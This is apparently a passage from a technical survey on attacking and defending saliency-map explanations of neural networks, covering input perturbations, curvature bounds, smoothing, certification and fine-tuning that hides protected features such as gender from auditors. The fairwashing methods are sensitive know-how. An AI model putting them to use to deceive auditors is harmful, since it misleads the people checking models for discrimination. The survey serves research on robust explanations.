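In all six cases the attacker also has to know which explainer the auditor will use, or be able to obtain its output. Dombrowski and colleagues optimised a separate image for each of their six explainers, so their results show that each explainer's map can be redirected, but not that one image can redirect all six. An auditor who ran LRP on an image optimised against integrated gradients might still see a map close to the original. An attacker who expected several explainers could add a loss term for each, though a small perturbation might not satisfy all the terms at once.

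Babadi and Karimipour tested transfer directly by applying three other explainers to images they had optimised against CLIP's own heatmap. The resulting explanations also shifted. The paper gives only example pictures, without measurements, and the three explainers produced diffuse maps even for clean images, which makes it hard to tell a successful attack from ordinary noise.

They did measure transfer between models. The overlap of top patches was between 0.44 and 0.58 when they tested an image on the version of CLIP it was made for, and between 0.59 and 0.86 on the other versions. An attacker without access to the exact model could therefore use a related public model instead, but would usually change the explanation less. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues suggest using this kind of transfer to avoid queries altogether, but leave it to future work.

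## Why small perturbations suffice, and what limits them

Attacks on saliency maps succeed with changes too small for anyone to see. A model with only two features shows how this can happen. Let the model return the larger of its two inputs, which takes a single ReLU unit:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

The inputs (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) differ by 0.01 in each feature, and the model returns 1.00 for both. But the unit switches off between them, which changes the gradient from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so a saliency map gives all the credit to feature 1 at the first input and to feature 2 at the second. An image network has a great many such units for an attacker to choose from.

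Replacing the ReLU with softplus turns the switch into a gradual transition. The gradient becomes

$$\nabla f_\beta(x) = (s,\; 1-s), \qquad s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (x_1 - x_2)}},$$

and its value at the two inputs depends on $\beta$:

| Unit | Gradient at (1.00, 0.99) | Gradient at (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Softplus, $\beta = 100$ | (0.731, 0.269) | (0.269, 0.731) |
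| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.475, 0.525) |
| Softplus, $\beta = 1$ | (0.5025, 0.4975) | (0.4975, 0.5025) |

At $\beta = 1$ the flip has disappeared, but the gradient also no longer shows which feature decided the output when the two features are close in value. At the input (5, 1), where they are further apart, the gradient for $\beta = 1$ is (0.982, 0.018), so the larger feature can still be identified. Smoothing blurs differences that are small compared with $1/\beta$.

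### The curvature bound

Dombrowski and colleagues, whose attack makes a saliency map match a chosen target, used differential geometry to explain why it works. For a network whose input has $d$ pixel values, the inputs that give the same output as $x$ form a surface with $d - 1$ dimensions. The gradient at any point is perpendicular to this surface. An attacker who keeps the output constant moves along the surface, so the direction of the gradient changes only as the surface bends. In the max model, the inputs with an output of 1 form one line that runs up to the point (1, 1) and another that runs left from there, and the gradient turns abruptly by 90 degrees at the corner where they meet.

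Principal curvatures measure how sharply a surface bends at a point, with one value for each of $d - 1$ perpendicular directions along it. Let $n(x)$ be the gradient rescaled to length one, which leaves the relative importance of the pixels as it was. For a network with softplus units, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

$$\|n(x) - n(\tilde{x})\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_g(x, \tilde{x}) \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d_g(x, \tilde{x}).$$

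Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value in the neighbourhood, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the weights. The geodesic distance $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$ along the surface.

The proof starts from the Hessian, the matrix of the network's second derivatives. A softplus unit's second derivative is at most $\beta/4$, so the size of the Hessian is at most $\beta$ times an expression in the weights. The principal curvatures come from the Hessian restricted to directions along the surface, divided by the length of the gradient, so bounding the Hessian also bounds the curvatures as long as the gradient is not too short. Adding up how much the gradient's direction turns along the path then gives the bound.

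In the two-feature example with a softplus unit, the max model's surface bends most sharply where the features are equal, and its curvature there is $\beta/\sqrt{2}$. For $\beta = 1$, the path between the two inputs is 0.0141 long, so the rescaled gradient can change by at most 0.0100, and its actual change is also 0.0100 to that precision. For $\beta = 100$, the bound is about 1.03 and the actual change is 0.84. For $\beta = 1{,}000$, the bound is above 10, which is uninformative because two vectors of length one can never differ by more than 2.

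The theorem assumes that the nearby part of the surface is connected and that the gradient's length stays above some positive number $c$ there. The constant $C$ contains $1/c$, so the bound is weak wherever the score has levelled off. Several things lie outside it:

- ReLU networks, for which $\beta$ is infinite.
- Attacks that hold the output only approximately constant, as the published ones do.
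- Explainers other than the gradient. The experiments suggest that LRP and its relatives behave similarly, but Dombrowski and colleagues leave the theory for them to future work.
- Any promise based on how alike two images look. The geodesic distance can be much longer than the straight line between two inputs. For the original max model it is 0.02 instead of 0.0141, and on a heavily folded surface the gap could be far larger.

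A later paper closes two of these gaps. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, drop the requirement that the output stay constant. If the Frobenius norm of the Hessian (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) never exceeds $H^*$, the gradient changes by at most $H^*$ times the length of any path between the inputs. Taking the straight line gives

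$$\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(\tilde{x})\| \le H^* \,\|\tilde{x} - x\|.$$

They also derive a bound for ReLU networks, which grows with the size of the weights and the number of kinks the path crosses.

These bounds show which quantities to reduce, but they are far too loose to guarantee anything about a particular saliency map. One network in the 2020 paper has $\beta = 10$ and six layers of weights with an average norm of 11.24. For a fully connected network with six layers of that norm, the formula gives an $H^*$ of about $10^{13}$. Dombrowski and colleagues measured an average Hessian norm of about 92 in their network, which is convolutional.

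### Whether the explainer or the model is at fault

Both gradients of the max model are correct in the sense that Ghorbani and colleagues defended, since each measures the model's sensitivity at its own input, but neither explains why the output is 1.00.

Some explainers change less between these two inputs because they compute a different quantity. With (0, 0) as the only reference row, SHAP gives the features 0.505 and 0.495 at the first input, since either one alone produces nearly the whole output. At the second input the scores swap, so each changes by only 0.01. Evaluating points beyond the input's immediate neighbourhood doesn't guarantee this stability, though. Integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 0) follows a straight line to the input, and the feature that is larger at the input is larger all along that line. It therefore returns (1.00, 0) at the first input and (0, 1.00)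 at the second.

Whether the model is flawed depends on its task. If a safety system should respond to the higher of two sensor readings, the max function is right, and training can't remove its kink without changing what the system computes. Image classification provides no comparable reason for a model to be sensitive to entirely different pixels in two photographs that look the same, so a smoother model would fix the cause of the problem.

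Smoothing only the explainer is easier because the deployed model is unchanged, which Dombrowski and colleagues count as an advantage. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, object that one network then classifies the image while another explains it, which "defeats the purpose of the explanation". The max model partly supports their objection. With a softplus unit at $\beta = 1$, it returns 1.69 for both inputs instead of 1.00, so the stable gradient belongs to a noticeably different function.

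### Smoothing the explainer

Dombrowski and colleagues derive a defence called $\beta$-smoothing from their theorem. The original ReLU network makes the prediction, and a copy with softplus units and a $\beta$ of around 1 produces the saliency map.

SmoothGrad, an older technique for removing visual noise from saliency maps, has a similar effect. It adds random noise $\epsilon_i$ to the image $N$ times and averages the gradients:

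$$g(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla f(x + \epsilon_i).$$

If the noise in each feature of the max model has a standard deviation of 1, feature 1 is larger in 50.3% of noisy copies of (1.00, 0.99). With enough copies, SmoothGrad therefore returns about (0.503, 0.497), almost the same as softplus with $\beta = 1$. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two methods agree exactly for a network with one ReLU unit if the noise follows a particular bell-shaped distribution, whose spread is about $1.7/\beta$ for a weight vector of length one. For deeper networks, they have no proof but observe that the maps look alike.

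Smoothing was first tested on images manipulated by an attacker who had not expected it. Lowering $\beta$ moved the manipulated maps away from the attacker's target and back towards the original explanation for every explainer tested. Adding more noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect.

An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed map directly. Dombrowski and colleagues ran 100 such attacks on the gradient and on LRP, using $\beta = 0.8$ for $\beta$-smoothing and 10 noisy copies for SmoothGrad. The manipulated maps resembled their targets less than without smoothing, and the images changed by a similar amount or more. The two defences worked about equally well, but $\beta$-smoothing takes much less compute because it needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each.

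In this comparison, the attacker had 1,500 steps against the gradient without smoothing but only 500 with $\beta$-smoothing, so some of the apparent protection may come from the shorter search. Attacks on LRP had the same number of steps with and without smoothing. At a low $\beta$, smoothing also makes gradient maps begin to look like those of LRP and guided backpropagation, so an auditor who adopts the defence gets a different kind of explanation even when nobody is attacking. Another way to repair the explainer is to project the map onto the surface of real data, which mainly defends against attacks on the weights.

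### Averaging several explainers

Rieger and Hansen keep the original network and average the maps of several explainers, after scaling each so that its values add up to one. They expected this to help because an attack on one explainer often fails on another. In their test on 100 images, attacks optimised against guided backpropagation mostly did not fool LRP. For the same reason, an auditor who keeps the choice of explainer secret, or picks one at random, would gain some protection even without averaging.

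Their theoretical argument starts from a hypothetical true explanation $e^*$. For $J$ explainers with maps $e_j$ and average $\bar{e}$,

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|e_j - e^*\|^2 = \|\bar{e} - e^*\|^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|e_j - \bar{e}\|^2 .$$

The average map is therefore at least as close to the truth as a typical explainer's map. This is a good reason to average when explainers make unrelated errors, but it doesn't show that averaging protects against attacks, because the identity holds for any map $e^*$, including the attacker's target. If an attacker brings all the individual maps close to the target, their average will be close to it too. Any protection has to come from the difficulty of moving several maps at once with one small perturbation. Rieger and Hansen conjecture that averaging different explainers smooths the result much as SmoothGrad does.

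To test the idea, they attacked the average of the gradient, guided backpropagation and LRP on VGG-16, using the method of Dombrowski and colleagues. The attacker knew the network's weights, the explainers and their proportions in the average. Rieger and Hansen measured how much more similar to the target the attack made each map, so a perfect defence would score zero:

| Attacked explainer | Gain in correlation with the target | Gain in overlap of the top 10% of pixels | Mean squared change to the image |
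|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.0027 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.0110 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.0047 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.0102 |
| Average of the first three | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.0013 |

The average did best, but the attack still moved its map a long way towards the target, raising the correlation by 0.54. This attack also changed the image only half as much as the next gentlest attack. Rieger and Hansen take this as further evidence of robustness, but it could equally mean that the attack did not use the full perturbation allowed to the others. In that case, a longer or more aggressive search might have closed part of the gap.

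In a second test, the attacker tried to erase all attribution from a square in the middle of the image. The average kept 14% of the square's original attribution, while the single explainers kept 1% to 6%. Averaging helped, but the attacker still removed most of the attribution there.

Averaging does not seem to make explanations worse in ordinary use. In a longer paper, *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, Rieger and Hansen (2019) removed the image segments that each explainer ranked highest and measured how quickly the network's output fell. On five ImageNet networks, the average did at least as well as the best single explainer. But this average combined a different set of explainers, including SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, so the result does not carry over directly to the mixture in the attack test. The paper also proposes dividing the average at each pixel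 by the disagreement between the explainers. They did not consider this version as a defence, because the division makes it awkward to optimise an attack against it.

### Training models with stable explanations

If the curvature of the network is the cause, training can reduce it directly. The 2020 paper by Dombrowski and colleagues combines three ways to do so. Weight decay keeps the weights small, softplus units with a low $\beta$ round off the kinks during training as well as during explanation, and a penalty on the Hessian reduces curvature at the training images:

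$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \zeta \sum_{x} \|H(x)\|_F^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\zeta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Computing the whole Hessian would take one backward pass for each pixel. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate its norm from a random vector $v$ whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1:

$$\|H\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\Big[\big\|\nabla_x \big(v^\top \nabla_x f(x)\big)\big\|^2\Big].$$

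Each sample needs only two backward passes, and a single sample per image already had a relative error of just 6%.

They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of the three techniques. To measure stability, they added Gaussian noise to all 10,000 test images and calculated the correlation between the gradient maps before and after. These are results for noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range:

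| Network | Test accuracy | Correlation of maps |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no weight decay | 85.75% | 0.32 |
| ReLU, moderate weight decay | 88.63% | 0.45 |
| Softplus ($\beta = 10$), same weight decay | 88.84% | 0.49 |
| The same with $\zeta = 10^{-6}$ | 88.24% | 0.73 |
| The same with $\zeta = 10^{-4}$ | 86.54% | 0.88 |
| The same with $\zeta = 10^{-2}$ | 82.72% | 0.90 |

Moderate weight decay improved both accuracy and stability. Adding the weak Hessian penalty achieved most of the remaining gain in stability but lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. The strongest penalty lowered accuracy by about six points and added little stability. The version with $\zeta = 10^{-6}$ also helped explainers that were already steadier. Compared with the plain ReLU network, it raised the correlation from 0.53 to 0.82 for integrated gradients and from 0.91 to 0.98 for LRP.

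All these figures are for random noise, whereas an attacker searches for the worst direction. For small perturbations, random noise changes the gradient by an amount proportional to the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, which the penalty reduces. A perturbation of the same length in the worst direction can change the gradient by up to $\sqrt{d}$ times as much, or about 55 times for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The experiments show that training can make explanations stable under noise, but not how well the same networks would resist an optimised attack.

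*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) focuses more closely on the worst direction. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, its training loss penalises only the largest principal curvature, whereas their own penalty acts roughly on all of them. The paper also proposes averaging explanations over points drawn uniformly from around the input, a method related to SmoothGrad.

A network with lower curvature can have less stable maps. One of the CIFAR-10 networks was trained with ten times the moderate weight decay and no Hessian penalty. Its average Hessian norm was 9.5, about half that of the network with $\zeta = 10^{-6}$, but its maps were less stable under noise, with a correlation of 0.64 compared with 0.73. Strong weight decay probably also shrinks the gradient, so a smaller change is enough to rearrange the map.

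*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) bases a different training objective on this problem. People usually look at the few highest-ranked features, and the distance between two maps is a poor guide to whether those features have changed. In one image example, the manipulated map closer to the original shared only 36% of its top 50 pixels with the original, while a more distant map shared 92%. Similarly, in the max model with softplus at $\beta = 1$, the two gradients are almost identical, but the top-ranked feature still changes from the first feature to the second.

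Chen and colleagues therefore consider the gap $h_{ij}(x) = g_i(x) - g_j(x)$ between a feature $i$ among the top $k$ and a feature $j$ outside it. They define the ranking thickness $\Theta_{ij}$ as the average gap along the lines from $x$ to perturbed inputs $x'$:

$$\Theta_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\int_0^1 h_{ij}\big((1-t)\,x + t\,x'\big)\,dt\right] \;\ge\; h_{ij}(x) - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\|H_i(x) - H_j(x)\| .$$

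$H_i$ is the row of the Hessian for feature $i$, and $\epsilon$ is the largest allowed perturbation. A small Hessian protects the ranking only if the gap is large enough. The lower bound uses only the Hessian at $x$, so it is reliable only if the Hessian varies little near $x$.

Their training method, R2ET, widens the gaps and reduces curvature at the same time:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 - \lambda_1 \sum_{i \le k}\,\sum_{j > k} h_{ij}(x) + \lambda_2 \|H(x)\| .$$

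With $\lambda_1 = 0$ this is again a curvature penalty. Chen and colleagues prove that R2ET is equivalent to a form of adversarial training, in which the developer searches for the worst perturbation of each training example and trains the model to withstand it. R2ET skips this search, which reduces computation by a factor equal to the number of attack steps. A faster version compares only some of the feature pairs.

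Unlike the noise tests on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues' experiments use attackers who know the model's weights and optimise the perturbation. They report that R2ET kept the top features more stable than curvature penalties and adversarial training did, across several kinds of network and data, without losing accuracy. They also found that attacks designed to change the ranking did more damage than attacks designed to maximise distance, so testing a defence only against the latter may overstate its strength.

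The paper's worst-case analysis gives a weaker assurance than its title suggests. It derives the maximum number of steps a particular algorithm can take before it either swaps a pair of features or fails, and this maximum rises as the gaps widen. But the attacker can still succeed early, and other algorithms may be faster.

### Certified attributions

A certificate is a guarantee that no perturbation up to a stated size can change some property of the explanation. Most certificates for saliency maps rely on randomised smoothing, which replaces a single explanation with the majority result over many noisy copies of the input.

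The first guarantees covered the image as a whole. In 2019, Levine and colleagues studied a version of SmoothGrad that averages simplified maps. They derived a lower bound on the share of top-ranked pixels that stay in the top $k$ after any perturbation up to a given length. Liu and colleagues tightened the bound in 2022 and extended it to other ways of measuring the perturbation. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that a guarantee of this kind is a single number. For example, a doctor could know that at least 60% of the highlighted pixels are secure without knowing which ones.

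Their method gives a separate guarantee for each pixel and works with any explainer:

1. Reduce the map to two classes by labelling the top $K$% of pixels "important" and the rest "not important".
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image, compute the map again and record each pixel's label. Repeat this $n$ times.
3. Certify a pixel if it has the same label with a probability above a threshold $\tau$, according to a statistical test on the samples. Otherwise abstain.

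A certified pixel keeps its majority label under every perturbation $\delta$ that satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Shifting the centre of the noise by less than $R$ can lower the label's probability from $\tau$, but not as far as one half. Anani and colleagues mostly used $\sigma = 0.15$, $\tau = 0.75$ and $n = 100$, which gives a radius of 0.10 with 99.9% confidence.

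In the max model, feature 1 has the larger gradient in only 52% of the noisy copies of (1.00, 0.99) at this noise level, so the method would abstain on both features rather than give the auditor an arbitrary answer. It could certify one feature as more important only if their values differed by more than about 0.14.

Anani and colleagues certified 12 explainers on five ImageNet networks, using 100 images. In maps computed for individual input pixels, the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation had almost no certifiable pixels. LRP did much better, and RISE did best. RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks and scores each pixel by how the network responds when that pixel is visible. Nearly all the methods were more certifiable when applied to the network's last spatial layer, which gives a coarser map.

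A useless map can also have a high share of certified pixels. On convolutional networks, the gradient and guided backpropagation had the most certified pixels at the last layer, because their maps there were almost the same grid for every image. To detect this, Anani and colleagues joined four images of different classes into one and checked whether the certified important pixels fell in the image of the right class. The two grid-like maps did no better than chance. They also deleted the certified important pixels and measured the drop in the network's confidence. At the input layer, the drop was steepest for LRP and RISE, which suggests that the deleted pixels mattered to the prediction.

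The certified perturbations are very small. The radius limits the combined length of all the changes, and a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If these run from 0 to 1, a perturbation at the certified radius of 0.10, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about 0.00026. The main experiment of Ghorbani and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8/255 per value. An attack that used this full limit at every value would have a length of about 12, or 120 times the certified radius. The guarantee also applies only to the majority map over noisy images, so it does not protect an auditor who looks at the explainer's ordinary map.

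A larger radius requires more noise or a stricter threshold. More noise made most explainers less stable, so the method certified fewer pixels. With a threshold of 0.95, it certified no pixels from 100 samples, and Anani and colleagues conclude that it would need more samples. Each sample is a complete explanation, which takes little computation for the gradient but a lot for RISE. They used 6,000 masks for each RISE explanation, so 100 samples take 600,000 passes through the network for one image.

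*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) certifies explanations against the reverse attack, which changes the prediction and keeps the explanation.

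## Changing the weights while keeping the predictions

An attacker who controls the model can change its weights instead of its inputs. A single change to the weights can falsify the explanations for every image or loan application the model later processes, whereas an attacker who perturbs inputs must do so for each one. This method suits a supplier of pretrained networks or a developer who wants to pass an audit.

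The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. The attacker uses a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}} .$$

$\mathcal{L}_0$ is the ordinary classification loss, which keeps the model accurate. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$ measures how far the explanations are from those the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses. The kinks of ReLU units obstruct attacks on the input but not this attack, because the gradient map depends on the weights even where it doesn't change with the image.

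### Four ways to falsify a saliency map

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, tried four versions of the explanation loss. Let $g(f, x)$ be the original map of an image with $p$ map positions and $g(\tilde{f}, x)$ the map after fine-tuning:

| Objective | Loss for one image | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Location | $\frac{1}{p}\lVert g(\tilde{f},x) - m \rVert^2$ | Matches a fixed mask $m$, here a bright frame around the edge of the image |
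| Top-k | $\sum_{j \in B} \lvert g_j(\tilde{f},x) \rvert$, where $B$ holds the top $k$% of pixels in the original map | Removes attribution from the pixels that mattered most |
| Centre of mass | $-\lVert C(g(\tilde{f},x)) - C(g(f,x)) \rVert_1$, where $C$ is the map's centre of mass | Moves the bright area away from where it was |
| Swap | $\frac{1}{2p}\big(\lVert g^{1}(\tilde{f},x) - g^{2}(f,x) \rVert^2 + \lVert g^{2}(\tilde{f},x) - g^{1}(f,x) \rVert^2\big)$ | Exchanges the maps for two classes, 1 and 2 |

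They chose African elephants and fire engines for the swap and built 1,300 composite images containing both. They used 1,100 for the explanation loss and kept 200 for testing. They still computed the classification loss on the ordinary ImageNet training set, which they describe as the key to keeping the network accurate.

They fine-tuned three pretrained networks against Grad-CAM and against LRP, with the LRP map taken at a late layer instead of at the pixels. Then they counted how often the attack succeeded on images not used in the fine-tuning: 10,000 ImageNet validation images for the first three objectives and the 200 spare composites for the swap.

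| Objective | Explainer attacked | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | LRP | 87.5% | 83.2% | 26.6% |
| Location | Grad-CAM | 89.2% | 97.3% | 81.8% |
| Top-k | LRP | 96.3% | 61.5% | 53.8% |
| Top-k | Grad-CAM | 96.0% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Centre of mass | LRP | 99.9% | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| Centre of mass | Grad-CAM | 81.0% | 67.3% | 72.7% |
| Swap (elephant / fire engine) | LRP | 94.5% / 95.0% | 34.0% / 31.5% | 0% / 0% |
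| Swap (elephant / fire engine) | Grad-CAM | 1.0% / 70.0% | 76.0% / 87.5% | 4.0% / 0% |

These success rates depend on the thresholds, which Heo and colleagues set by comparing the loss with how the maps looked. They suspect that the threshold for the swap was too strict for DenseNet121, whose maps had visibly changed in some examples. A centre-of-mass attack succeeded if the centre moved by at least a tenth of the image's diagonal. Even allowing for the choice of thresholds, making a map useless was clearly easier than making it highlight a particular wrong object.

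Fine-tuning lowered top-1 accuracy on the full validation set by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. The largest drop was in ResNet50, from 76.1% to 73.0%, under the location attack on LRP. The paper doesn't report how many individual predictions changed. The drop could be larger for a single class. In VGG19, where the swap against LRP worked best, accuracy on fire engines fell from 94% to 78%. Heo and colleagues consider this close to the original because it is based on only 50 images, and in ResNet50 the same attack raised accuracy on fire engines from 88% to 94%.

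Falsifying one explainer often falsified another. After the top-k attack on LRP, Grad-CAM also failed for 32% of images on VGG19, 46% on ResNet50 and 62% on DenseNet121. When the attack targeted Grad-CAM instead, LRP failed for 31%, 5% and 2%. The LRP swap on VGG19 transferred to Grad-CAM at a rate of 96.5% for both classes. Heo and colleagues attribute the transfer to the explainers' shared reliance on gradients, but have no explanation for the asymmetry. Agreement between two gradient-based explainers therefore gives an auditor poor evidence that nobody has tampered with the weights.

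### Hiding a protected feature

Heo and colleagues opened their paper with a network that predicts income from the Adult census dataset. LRP gave high scores to race and sex. A location attack that set the target for both to zero removed them from the explanation with essentially no loss of accuracy. Heo and colleagues didn't measure whether the network still discriminated.

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, took up that question. Their attack penalises the sensitivity of the classification loss to one protected feature $j$, averaged over the $n$ training cases:

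$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_0}{\partial x^{(i)}_j} \right| .$$

They ran 100 steps with $\alpha = 3$. A much smaller $\alpha$ barely affected the explanations, and a very large one produced a model that ignored every feature and gave everyone the same answer. The networks were small, with 100 units in each hidden layer, and the team averaged the results over networks of different depths:

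| Dataset | Protected features hidden | Change in test accuracy (points) | Test decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Age, gender, race | 2.7–3.1 | 10–11% |
| Bank marketing | Age, marital status | 2.2–2.3 | 7–8% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Age, race, sex | 2.7–3.2 | 18–19% |
| German Credit | Age, gender | 4.2–5.8 | 16–18% |

The attack preserves predictions only loosely. Accuracy changed by a few percentage points, but the attack reversed the decision for up to one in five people.

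The attack moved gender far down the feature rankings in the Adult data, from an average rank between 3.9 and 6.6, depending on the explainer, to one between 10.6 and 12.6, near the bottom of the list. This held for all six explainers tested: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LIME and SHAP. The attack transferred to LIME and SHAP even though its penalty uses only a gradient. It also worked on test cases that neither the original nor the modified network was trained on.

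Dimanov and colleagues measured unfairness in three ways: whether two groups receive the good outcome equally often, whether deserving members of each group receive it equally often, and whether the model is equally accurate for both groups. The modified networks became more unfair for some features, less unfair for others, and stayed about the same for the rest. The accuracy measure changed least. The attack reliably hid the feature but had no consistent effect on discrimination, so an auditor who saw a low importance score for gender could not tell whether the model discriminated by gender.

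Even an accurate attribution of zero to gender would not show that a model is fair. Dimanov and colleagues describe a model that ignores gender and decides on loans for one woman and four men. It refuses the woman, who deserves a loan, but approves both men who deserve one and correctly refuses the other two. A model can also infer gender from other features, such as whether someone is listed as a husband or a wife.

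### How the data leave the explanation free

Suppose that two features are equal in every real case. The functions $x_1$, $x_2$ and $10x_1 - 9x_2$ then give the same prediction for all real data, but their gradients have nothing in common. Each gradient splits into a part along the direction in which the data vary, which is $(1, 1)$, and a part at right angles to it:

| Model | Gradient | Part along the data | Part across the data |
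|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| $x_2$ | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| $10x_1 - 9x_2$ | (10, −9) | (0.5, 0.5) | (9.5, −9.5) |

The part along the data is the same for all three because it describes how the prediction changes from one real case to another. Training does not constrain the part across the data, which describes what would happen in cases that never occur, so an attacker can choose it freely.

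Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) turned this argument into a theorem in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. (Fairwashing means making a model look fairer than it is.) They assume that the data lie on a smooth $m$-dimensional surface inside the $d$-dimensional space of all possible inputs, with $m$ much smaller than $d$. Images are the standard example, because most arrangements of pixels are meaningless noise and realistic pictures differ from one another in relatively few ways.

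Take any smooth model $f$ with bounded derivatives and any target map $t(x)$, both scaled so that no derivative or map value exceeds 0.5 in size. The theorem states that another model $\tilde{f}$ exists which satisfies, for every $x$ on the surface,

$$\tilde{f}(x) = f(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \big(g_i(\tilde{f},x) - t_i(x)\big)^2 \le \frac{m}{d} .$$

The proof uses local coordinates in which the first $m$ run along the surface and the rest are zero on it. It adds the term $\sum_{i>m} v_i x_i$ to $f$. This term is zero on the surface, so the predictions stay the same, but its derivative in direction $i$ is $v_i$, which the attacker sets to the target value. A standard technique then joins the local pieces into one smooth function. The explanation can differ from the target only in the $m$ directions along the surface, and each adds at most 1 to the sum. The model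 $10x_1 - 9x_2$ has this form, since it equals $x_1 + 9(x_1 - x_2)$ and the second term is zero whenever the features are equal.

The proof covers the gradient, gradient times input and one variant of LRP. For FashionMNIST's $28 \times 28$ images of clothing, Anders and colleagues approximated the surface with 30 dimensions out of 784, which gives a bound of 0.038. That permits a typical error of about 0.2 per pixel, on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5. The theorem also establishes only that a suitable function exists, not that fine-tuning a given network will find it.

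For a linear model, the attacker can work out the new weights by hand. Anders and colleagues imagine a bank whose model scores applicants as $0.9\,x_{\text{gender}} + 0.1\,x_{\text{income}}$, with gender coded as 1 for men and −1 for women. The bank adds tax paid as a third feature, which is always 0.4 times income, and adds $1000\,(0.4\,x_{\text{income}} - x_{\text{taxes}})$ to the score. The extra term is always zero, so each applicant gets the same decision as before. But the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, and gender's share of the gradient falls from 90% to less than 0.1%.

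This extreme version would be easy to expose. An error of 0.001 in the tax figure would change the score by 1, enough to move the probability of approval from 50% to 73%. With a multiplier of 10 instead of 1,000, the same error would change the score by only 0.01, and gender's share would still drop to 6%.

For neural networks there is no formula, so Anders and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model with the loss

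$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_x \lVert f(x) - \tilde{f}(x) \rVert^2 + \gamma \sum_x \lVert g(\tilde{f},x) - t \rVert^2 .$$

The first term is stricter than Heo and colleagues' because it ties each output to the original model's output instead of the correct label. The target was a picture of the number 42. The experiments used small convolutional networks for FashionMNIST and the handwritten digits of MNIST, and VGG16 for CIFAR-10. For every explainer and dataset, the manipulated maps had a structural similarity to the target of around 0.8, where 1 means identical. A single network reproduced the 42 under gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, and the effect held on test images.

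The paper reports that accuracy changed by about 0.2%, which fits the two simpler datasets. On CIFAR-10, however, its figures show a larger drop, from 92.47% to between 91.53% and 92.08%. The mean squared difference between the two networks' class probabilities was also largest on CIFAR-10, at 0.006 to 0.009, compared with about 0.001 on MNIST.

### Projecting the explanation onto the data

If the attacker can control only the part of the gradient that points away from the data, an auditor can discard it. Anders and colleagues multiply the map by a matrix $P$ that keeps only the directions along the surface at $x$. In the two-feature example,

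$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and all three gradients become (0.5, 0.5). In general, two models that agree everywhere on the surface have identical projected gradients. For the bank, the projected explanation again shows gender as the dominant feature.

The auditor has to estimate the surface from data, and a small error matters most when the manipulation is strong. Suppose the auditor takes the direction of the data to be $(1, 1.1)$, which is less than three degrees off. The projected gradient of $x_1$ is then about (0.45, 0.50), close to the correct answer, but that of $10x_1 - 9x_2$ is about (0.045, 0.050), about ten times too small. This is because the projection now includes some of the gradient's large component perpendicular to the data, which cancels most of the component along the data.

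Anders and colleagues estimated the surface in two ways. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, they found the training images nearest to the one being explained and fitted a flat 30-dimensional plane through them. This failed on CIFAR-10, where an image's nearest neighbours are different pictures rather than slight variations of it. For that dataset, they trained an autoencoder for each class, which compresses images to a short code and reconstructs them. They then estimated the surface from the directions in which the reconstruction moves as the code changes. The calculation took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They describe the same step for ImageNet as computationally demanding and challenging.

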